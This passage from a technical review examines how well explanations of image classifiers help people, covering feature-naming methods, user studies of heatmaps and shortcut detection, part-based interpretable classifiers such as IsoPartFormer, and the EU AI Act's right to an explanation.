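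About 440 people took part, and the analysis covers roughly 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the quality checks. The table gives the scores, with pointing scores multiplied by 100.

| Network | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
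| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on pointing, plausibility and agreement. People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood a network's features. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, although that network came last on pointing and agreement and second to last on plausibility.

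The size of the gap depends on the measure. The pointing task uses a heatmap as its answer key, so it has all the problems of attribution maps. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with heatmaps from another method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell behind both DINOv3 and CLIP. People might also do fairly well by clicking on the main object, whatever the feature is. A control with uninformative images, like the one for the older task, would show how much this helps. ViT-B has a clear lead on agreement, which needs no answer key.

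The differences between autoencoders probably don't explain the gap. When the researchers counted only stable features, no network's pointing score changed by more than 3.3 points, and both supervised networks still scored above all the foundation models. But the supervised networks had trained on category labels, so their last layer, the only one tested, may contain more features that match everyday categories.

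### What goes with readability

Colin and colleagues also looked for properties of the networks that predict these scores. The best was locality, meaning how far a feature's response is concentrated in a small part of the image. For a heatmap $x$ with $n$ pixels, they measured it as

$$H(x) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \|x\|_1/\|x\|_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

which is 0 if all pixels are equally bright and 1 if only one is lit. Across the six networks, locality had a correlation of 0.91 with pointing, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. It makes sense that people find it easier to name something when they can see exactly where it is. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features, and it scored almost 9 points higher than DINOv2 on pointing.

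The scoring rule for pointing doesn't create this result, since random clicks would score lower on a concentrated map than on an even one. But locality comes from the same heatmaps that people saw, and those heatmaps also determined the pointing scores and the image parts used for plausibility. Of the three measures, agreement depends least on the heatmaps and has the weakest correlation with locality.

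Readability also correlated with how closely a network's broad groupings matched people's, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. It correlated weakly, between 0.14 and 0.30, with how much networks and people use the same regions of an image. A network that relies on an elephant's ear, as a person would, may still represent the ear in a form that people can't interpret.

The paper's title refers to another result, that readability did not correlate significantly with performance. ImageNet accuracy had correlations of −0.48 with pointing, −0.60 with plausibility and −0.48 with agreement. Colin and colleagues conclude that readability and performance are largely independent and that there is no trade-off. Six networks are too few to show this. With so few, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.81 in size to be significant, and by a standard approximation, a measured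 value of −0.48 is compatible with true values from about −0.93 to 0.54. The correlations with performance at dividing an image into labelled regions were also negative, from −0.54 to −0.77, while those for a third task were close to zero. The data are therefore compatible with a considerable trade-off. The locality result also calls for caution because the sample is so small, although its correlations are much stronger.

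### Names from a language model

People can't study thousands of features one by one, so researchers have begun using language models to name them. They usually show a model the images that activate a feature most strongly and ask what the images have in common. The resulting name can be wrong. Ferrando and colleagues describe a feature that responded to tangled branches but that this method named "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms".

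Their alternative, called steering, works on systems that connect a vision encoder (a network that turns images into lists of numbers) to a language model. They give the encoder a blank white image. At one layer, they add the feature's direction $d_i$ to the activations $h_j$ at every position $j$:

$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + \alpha\, d_i$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Then they ask the language model to describe what the image highlights. There are no photographs, so there is no bird to distract it, and for the branches the answer was a dense cluster of thin, intertwining branches with dark berries. A third method steers the encoder while it processes the five photographs that excite the feature most.

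Ferrando and colleagues checked the names in four ways. They used a segmentation program to mark where the named thing appears in photographs, and compared the marked areas with the regions where the feature responds, using the same overlap measure as Network Dissection. They used CLIP to score how well the name fits those regions. They had an image generator draw pictures from the name and measured how strongly the feature responded to them. They also calculated the AUC, which here is the probability that the feature responds more to a generated picture than to a random photograph. As a control, they also steered with random directions. The table shows the results for 1,000 features of the encoder in Google's Gemma 3.

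| Source of the name | Overlap | CLIP score | Response to generated pictures | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top images | 0.206 | 0.190 | 0.365 | 0.740 |
| Steering | 0.204 | 0.186 | 0.353 | 0.691 |
| Both | 0.209 | 0.193 | 0.518 | 0.806 |
| Steering with a random direction | 0.149 | 0.179 | 0.008 | 0.439 |

Generating pictures from the names is the most informative check. Pictures generated from names given to random directions produced almost no response, so the real names must describe something that activates the feature. The CLIP score is nearly useless here, since names from random directions scored 0.179 and the best method only 0.193. Overlap is not much better, because names from random directions reached almost three quarters of the best score.

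A language model can also produce a name that doesn't come from the feature. The largest version of Gemma 3 described a stylised bird in flight when it was shown the blank image without any steering. The two smaller versions correctly reported a blank image, although the largest gave the best names overall. Ferrando and colleagues took the best of the three names for each feature and discarded those that fell below modest thresholds for overlap and response. This left names for about 5,000 of the 7,690 features that were ever active.

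Names that pass these checks can still be too broad. If a feature responds to floppy ears and the language model labels it "dog", the name would pass, because many generated pictures of dogs will have floppy ears and excite the feature, while most random photographs will not excite it. But the name would mislead anyone trying to learn why the classifier failed on a dog with pointed ears. Cammarata and colleagues dealt with this problem by drawing near misses, such as sharp angles in place of curves. Researchers could test a name in the same way with an image generator, for instance by generating dogs with pointed ears and checking whether the feature still responds.

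## Whether explanations let people understand a classifier

An explanation can describe a classifier accurately and still not help its reader, so researchers also test how well people understand the classifier. Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its answer to a new photograph, tell its right answers from its wrong ones, or notice that it relies on a shortcut. A person may be able to do one of these but not the others.

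### Predicting the classifier's next answer

For *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their quality checks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers to seven new ones. Most participants saw a heatmap with each photograph they studied, but not during the tests, because a heatmap can give the answer away. One comparison group saw no heatmaps, and another saw maps that marked eye-catching regions and were unrelated to the classifier.

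Each of the three tasks used a different classifier. The first distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second sorted the leaves of two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. The third was a ResNet-50 that had misclassified half of a set of kit fox and red fox photographs. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three tests.

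| Shown while studying | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Eye-catching regions | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

Grad-CAM helped greatly with huskies and wolves, and several methods helped with leaves. None of the six methods tested helped with foxes.

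Heatmaps tended to help people more when the highlighted regions looked different for the two labels. When a heatmap highlights snow for one label and grass for the other, a person can see the rule. But both kinds of fox have ears, and a heatmap over the ears doesn't show whether the classifier used their width, colour or outline. The faithfulness of the heatmaps did not explain how useful they were, and some methods that did best on a deletion test were among the least useful to people. Colin and colleagues conclude that heatmaps show where a classifier found its evidence but not what the evidence was. Fel later responded with CRAFT, a method that extracts the concepts a network uses and estimates the importance of each.

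This account is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from three tasks that also differed in other ways. The husky classifier followed one simple rule, whereas a ResNet-50's mistakes on foxes may have many causes. Fifteen examples may be too few for people to learn those causes, whatever explanation they are given.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, controlled the rule completely. They simulated the classifier, and they used curves instead of photographs so that their 200 participants couldn't use what they knew about animals. A curve belonged to class A if it had a peak at a certain place and to class B if it had a valley there. The place varied from curve to curve, and random ups and downs of similar size made the peak or valley hard to spot. A heatmap either marked the right place or was shifted so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped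 with the right place. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants used the heatmaps to classify 20 more.

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Participants averaged 69% with fully correct heatmaps, 62.5% with 85% overlap, 54% with 70% overlap and 52.5% with 55% overlap. The difference between the two best groups was too uncertain to interpret. Even with fully correct heatmaps, some people predicted very well while others stayed near chance, and only 14 of 51 could name peaks and valleys as the pattern that mattered. This supports the distinction between where and what, since the heatmap marked the right place but people still had to work out what to look for there. It also suggests that small gains in faithfulness may make no difference to users, although the study used curves instead of photographs and did not involve a real network.

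### Telling right answers from wrong ones

People who use a classifier often care less about predicting its answers than about knowing when to reject them. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help with this, using 19 experiments with 950 participants. They compared Grad-CAM with three networks designed to be interpretable: BagNet, which adds up evidence from small patches, and ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which compare parts of a photograph with stored examples.

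In one task, participants saw a photograph and an explanation of the classifier's answer, and judged whether the answer was right. The researchers left out the label names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. On average, participants accepted about 71% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones.

In another task, participants saw explanations for four possible labels and chose the label they thought was right. For bird photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, people with Grad-CAM heatmaps chose correctly 71% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. For photographs it had mislabelled, they found the right label only 26% of the time. When asked which label the classifier had chosen for those photographs, they were correct 54% of the time. When the classifier was wrong, the heatmaps therefore gave people some help in identifying its answer but almost none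 in finding the right one.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes *HIVE* for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales and for hiding how strongly each stored example matched. Kim and colleagues had simplified these explanations after pilot tests. A single ProtoPNet answer comes with ten stored examples, ten heatmaps, and a list of scores and weights. The criticism weakens the results for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, but not for Grad-CAM.

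Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared heatmaps with a much simpler explanation, which showed the three training photographs with the same label that were most similar to the new one in the network's own representation. Their 320 participants saw a photograph, a ResNet-34's label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was right. The table shows the percentage of their decisions that were correct.

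| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation, another heatmap method | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Map of the most prominent object, made without the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the similar photographs helped people significantly more than Grad-CAM, which did no better than a map made without the classifier. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with either the similar photographs or extremal perturbation than with only the label and the confidence.

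These scores are low partly because two thirds of the labels in the image pool were wrong, half of them because of adversarial changes. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, better than any group did on dogs. The researchers also estimated results for an ordinary mix of natural photographs. On ImageNet, using a fixed confidence threshold to accept or reject the classifier's labels gave the right decision 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the label and the confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and people with heatmaps were right up to 88.8% of the time. On dogs, only people with similar photographs (82.9%) did better than the threshold alone (81.1%).

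Similar photographs probably help because they show what a label means. If a network labels a bee-eater "lorikeet", pictures of lorikeets show a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacks. Similar photographs don't help when the wrong breed of dog looks almost identical to the right one. In both cases, the person learns about birds or dogs rather than about the network, so better joint decisions, though useful, don't prove that anyone understands the classifier.

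People's sense of how well they understand is also unreliable. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiments rated their understanding of the methods at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, and at 3.5 after seeing their scores. Baer and colleagues found that participants' ratings of the explanations were related to their prediction accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct. Users of real explanations rarely know whether the heatmaps are fully correct.

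### Finding a shortcut that nobody has mentioned

Explanations might still be useful if they exposed shortcuts like the horse photographer's copyright tag. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by training networks on X-rays and dog photographs with planted shortcuts. A tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background appeared with only one label. They counted a network as having learned the shortcut if adding the cue to images of other classes made it switch to the matching label more than 85% of the time.

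They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model themselves, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. These are the median ratings for classifiers that relied on a shortcut:

| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
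| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Only the warned participants who used TCAV rejected the classifier. TCAV measures how much a label depends on concepts the user chose in advance, so it can reveal reliance on a tag only if someone thought to test for tags. The other explanations made people doubt the classifier more than they did with no explanation, but not enough to reject it. Some of that doubt was indiscriminate, since unwarned people who saw influential training images also gave a median rating of 3 to a classifier without a shortcut.

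The team also compared the explanations by computer. Heatmaps gave little sign that a network relied on tags when the images contained none. If a tag was present, they often highlighted it even for networks that did not rely on it, much as Clark and colleagues later found with watermarks. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation reveal them. But a difference measured by the score helps users only if they can notice it and recognise what it means.

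### Drawings instead of heatmaps

Newer methods try to show what the evidence is, not only where it is. Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *SketchXplain*, explain a classifier of facial expressions with simple line drawings. The classifier first predicts facial movements, such as a raised inner eyebrow, and then predicts the expression from them. A separate program draws 24 strokes, starting from the parts of the face that mattered most to these predictions, and adjusts them to minimise

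$$L = -\cos(z_s, z_x) - \lambda_t \cos(z_s, z_y) + \lambda_\kappa\,\kappa$$

where $z_s$, $z_x$ and $z_y$ represent the sketch, the photograph and the predicted label as lists of numbers from CLIP, and $\kappa$ measures how sharply the strokes bend. The first two terms reward a sketch for resembling the photograph and for fitting the label.

In the main experiment, 176 people saw photographs, sketches or heatmaps for between 33 and 167 milliseconds and then named the expression and the facial movements. At 33 milliseconds, people matched the classifier's label more often with the sketches than with the original photographs. At longer exposures, they recalled more of the relevant facial movements from the sketches than from heatmaps or other drawings. Heatmaps shown without the photograph did worst, but a patch of colour alone contains very little information about a face.

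The experiment measured how quickly people could read a sketch. Participants named the expression they saw but did not predict the classifier's answers to new faces, so the experiment did not test whether they understood the classifier. The second term in the formula pulls each sketch towards the predicted label. If the classifier mistook an angry face for a happy one, the sketch might look happier than the face and make the mistake more convincing. This pull is weak and stops for the last 30% of the drawing process, but Zhang and colleagues did not test whether people could use the sketches to find errors. They describe the drawing process as a rationalisation that goes beyond the original classifier.

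*ProDG* (2026) generates pictures of the typical parts of objects in a class. In one question of its user study, participants chose which of two explanations matched a photograph, one from the classes that the photograph activated most strongly and one from random classes. They did significantly better than chance on ImageNet. This is evidence that the pictures contain information about the class, but people could also match a good drawing of an elephant's ear to a photograph of an elephant if the network had relied on the grass in the background.

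### What the successful tasks had in common

Explanations helped most when the classifier relied on one cue that people could see, name and tell apart from the alternative. Snow behind a husky is such a cue, and so is a tag once someone suspects it. Explanations helped much less when the labels looked alike, when the cue was something like a faint blur, or when nobody knew what to look for. People most need explanations in these harder cases, because they can test a visible cue they already suspect by editing the photograph.

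### Reasons in words

Many people now label photographs with vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. These models can also generate reasons for their labels. A reason such as "it has small ears and a rounded back" names the evidence, which a heatmap cannot do.

But the model writes this sentence as it writes any other text, from the photograph, the question and the label it has already given. The sentence may therefore be plausible without being faithful. It may even describe something that isn't in the photograph, as when Gemma 3 described a bird in a blank image.

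Someone can test a stated reason by editing the photograph. If the model's explanation cites the small ears, they can enlarge the ears and ask again. If the label stays the same, small ears were not necessary for it, though they may still have contributed. They can also add a cue that the model might not mention, such as a caption reading "African elephant" in a corner. If the label changes to "African elephant" and the explanation cites the shape of the ears, it omits the caption that caused the change. A conversation about only one version of the photograph can't reveal this omission.

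Incorrect explanations can do harm even when people are free to ignore them. Baer and colleagues review an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which people identified birds with help from an AI system. Deliberately wrong explanations made participants less accurate, especially non-experts. In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, people identified architectural styles using written explanations. Wrong explanations lowered their accuracy during the task and when they later worked alone. Both studies used obviously wrong explanations, so they don't show how much harm a subtly unfaithful one would do. It might do more, because people are less likely to notice it.

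### A classifier made of parts

In 2019, as Günther and colleagues recount, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called for an end to explaining networks after training because such explanations can be "misleading and often wrong". Rudin argues for models that are interpretable by design, in which the explanation is part of the computation.

ProtoPNet, which Rudin helped to develop, is the best-known image classifier of this kind. Trained on photographs of 200 bird species, it learns ten prototypes per species, each a small patch of a training photograph. Given a new photograph, it finds the region most similar to each prototype, scores the similarity and adds up the weighted scores. It can then show, for example, that the bird's wing looks like the wing of a certain species.

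ProtoPNet's similarity scores may not match people's judgments of similarity. Kim and colleagues found no significant positive relationship between the scores and people's ratings of the same pairs of patches. Someone who reads in an explanation that two wings look alike may therefore imagine a resemblance that did not affect the score.

A second problem is that the score for a region may depend on the rest of the photograph. Because of self-attention, a vision transformer's representation of a wing can include information about the beak. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams measured this in *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), using a version of ProtoPNet built on a transformer. When they replaced the pixels of each credited region with a uniform colour, 84% of the evidence remained, so most of the evidence credited to single regions had come from elsewhere in the photograph. The network identified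 82.9% of the birds correctly, but only 42.6% when it had to process each region separately, and 54.3% after retraining under that restriction.

They then built a classifier, IsoPartFormer, that avoids this by design. It divides the bird into up to six parts and processes each one without access to the others. It also processes each pair of parts together, and reports what the pair contributes as a separate term. The score for label $c$ is

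$$z_c = \sum_k s\,w_k\big(\cos(f_k, P_{ck}) - 1\big) + \frac{s'}{|E|}\sum_{(u,v)\in E}\big(\cos(f_{uv}, Q_{c,uv}) - 1\big)$$

where $f_k$ describes part $k$, $P_{ck}$ is the learned prototype of that part for the label, and $w_k$ is the part's share of the bird's area. $f_{uv}$ and $Q_{c,uv}$ are the same for a pair, $E$ is the set of pairs, and $s$ and $s'$ are learned scales. There are at most 21 terms per label, far fewer than in ResNet-50's last layer.

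IsoPartFormer identified 91.9% of the birds correctly, 0.7 percentage points less than the same design with unrestricted attention. It used a larger network than the ProtoPNet version did, so comparing their accuracy doesn't show which design is better. On most of the 11 collections tested, IsoPartFormer was at most slightly less accurate than older interpretable classifiers. It was less accurate than the best of them on some collections of everyday objects, partly because it doesn't use the background. Ignoring the background is an advantage for someone worried about shortcuts, such as identifying an aeroplane by the blue sky behind it.

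The credit given to each part also predicted the effect of removing it from the photograph. The rank correlation between claimed and actual effects was 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the other methods. The explanations were therefore more faithful, but a deep network still processes each part. They can show how much a wing contributed, but not which property of the wing mattered.

A pilot study with 33 people suggests that explanations still leave people struggling to understand a classifier. Participants saw explanations for four candidate species and picked the true one. They were right 43.4% of the time with IsoPartFormer, 40.4% with Grad-CAM and 39.4% with another part-based network. These percentages fit 99 answers per method, so IsoPartFormer's lead over Grad-CAM was three answers. When participants predicted the classifier's decision, the lead was larger, 51.5% to 38.4%. The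 only significant difference Tomczyk and colleagues report is from a third network, PDiscoFormer, with which participants were right 25.3% of the time on the first task.

### Testing instead of explaining

Other critics of explanations draw a different conclusion from Rudin's. The philosopher Alex John London argues that in medicine, proof that a system works reliably can matter more than knowing how it works. Doctors prescribed some drugs for decades before anyone understood how they worked, because experience and trials had shown that they helped. The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that people usually want explanations as a means to something else, such as avoiding errors or discrimination, and that there may be more direct ways to achieve it. Günther and colleagues cite Krishnan among several writers who find it unclear what explanations are meant to achieve.

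The experiments with people support part of this argument. If heatmaps don't help people reject wrong labels, a hospital would do better to spend its money on further tests. Users may still want the heatmaps. Although explanations had led participants in Kim and colleagues' study to accept most of the wrong answers, the participants said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate, with the largest gain required for high-risk uses.

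The usual objection is that a test can't reveal a shortcut that works equally well in the training and test data, as the tags on the horse photographs did. London's comparison with drugs partly answers it, since a good trial tests a drug on the kind of patient who will take it. A hospital could likewise test a pneumonia network on its own patients without knowing which cues the network uses.

But a trial can still miss a shortcut like the chest tube unless someone thinks to check untreated patients separately. An explanation that highlighted the tube could prompt that check. Explanations can therefore help people decide what to test, as heatmaps did with the aeroplane classifier's blue borders, even if they are poor evidence on their own.

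### People cannot fully explain themselves either

Another objection is that people don't meet the standard that critics set for networks. A birdwatcher can recognise a species at a glance but explain wrongly how they did it. In Zhang and colleagues' interviews, when participants could not describe the cue they had used to recognise an expression, they pointed at the face or drew on it. One saw that the skin was "expanding outwards" but did not know how to justify the judgement. In Baer and colleagues' study, some participants predicted the simulated classifier's answers accurately, so they could apply its rule or something close to it, but they described the wrong pattern when asked what it used.

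There are reasons to demand more from a network's explanations than from a radiologist's, even though a radiologist's account of a diagnosis may also be inaccurate. Trust in radiologists doesn't rest mainly on these accounts. Their colleagues have similar eyes and training and tend to make similar mistakes, so they have some idea of when a radiologist is likely to be wrong. Their intuition is a worse guide to a network's failures, because networks fail on different photographs from people, as Xu and colleagues found. One network can also make the same mistake in every hospital that uses it.

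Networks can also be held to a higher standard than radiologists, because anyone with access to a network can change a single detail of an X-ray and run it again as often as they like, whereas a radiologist can't forget the first image at will. The unreliability of human accounts is a good reason not to reject a network merely because it can't explain itself in words, but it does little to justify accepting an inaccurate explanation from a network, particularly when someone could check it.

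### A legal right to an explanation

The law already entitles people to an explanation of some decisions. Under Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, people can ask an organisation to explain a decision it based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects on them, and they must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and it must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This right covers some systems that recognise emotions, but not classifiers that sort holiday photographs.

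The article does not require any particular method, such as a heatmap, and Günther and colleagues note that scholars still debate how to interpret such rules. They think a developer can't simply invent an explanation, and that there should be some way to verify or contest it. They also cite Bordt and colleagues, who concluded that explanations produced after training fail to serve their purpose in many legal settings.

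A person who wants to contest a decision needs to find out whether it was wrong, and the heatmaps in Kim and colleagues' experiments did not reliably help people do this. It might help more to know which image the system used, what label it gave, how often it is wrong on similar images and whether a person checked the result. An organisation can provide all of this without knowing how the network computed the label. To check a complaint that the network relied on something irrelevant, such as the background of a photograph, the organisation would have to test the network itself.
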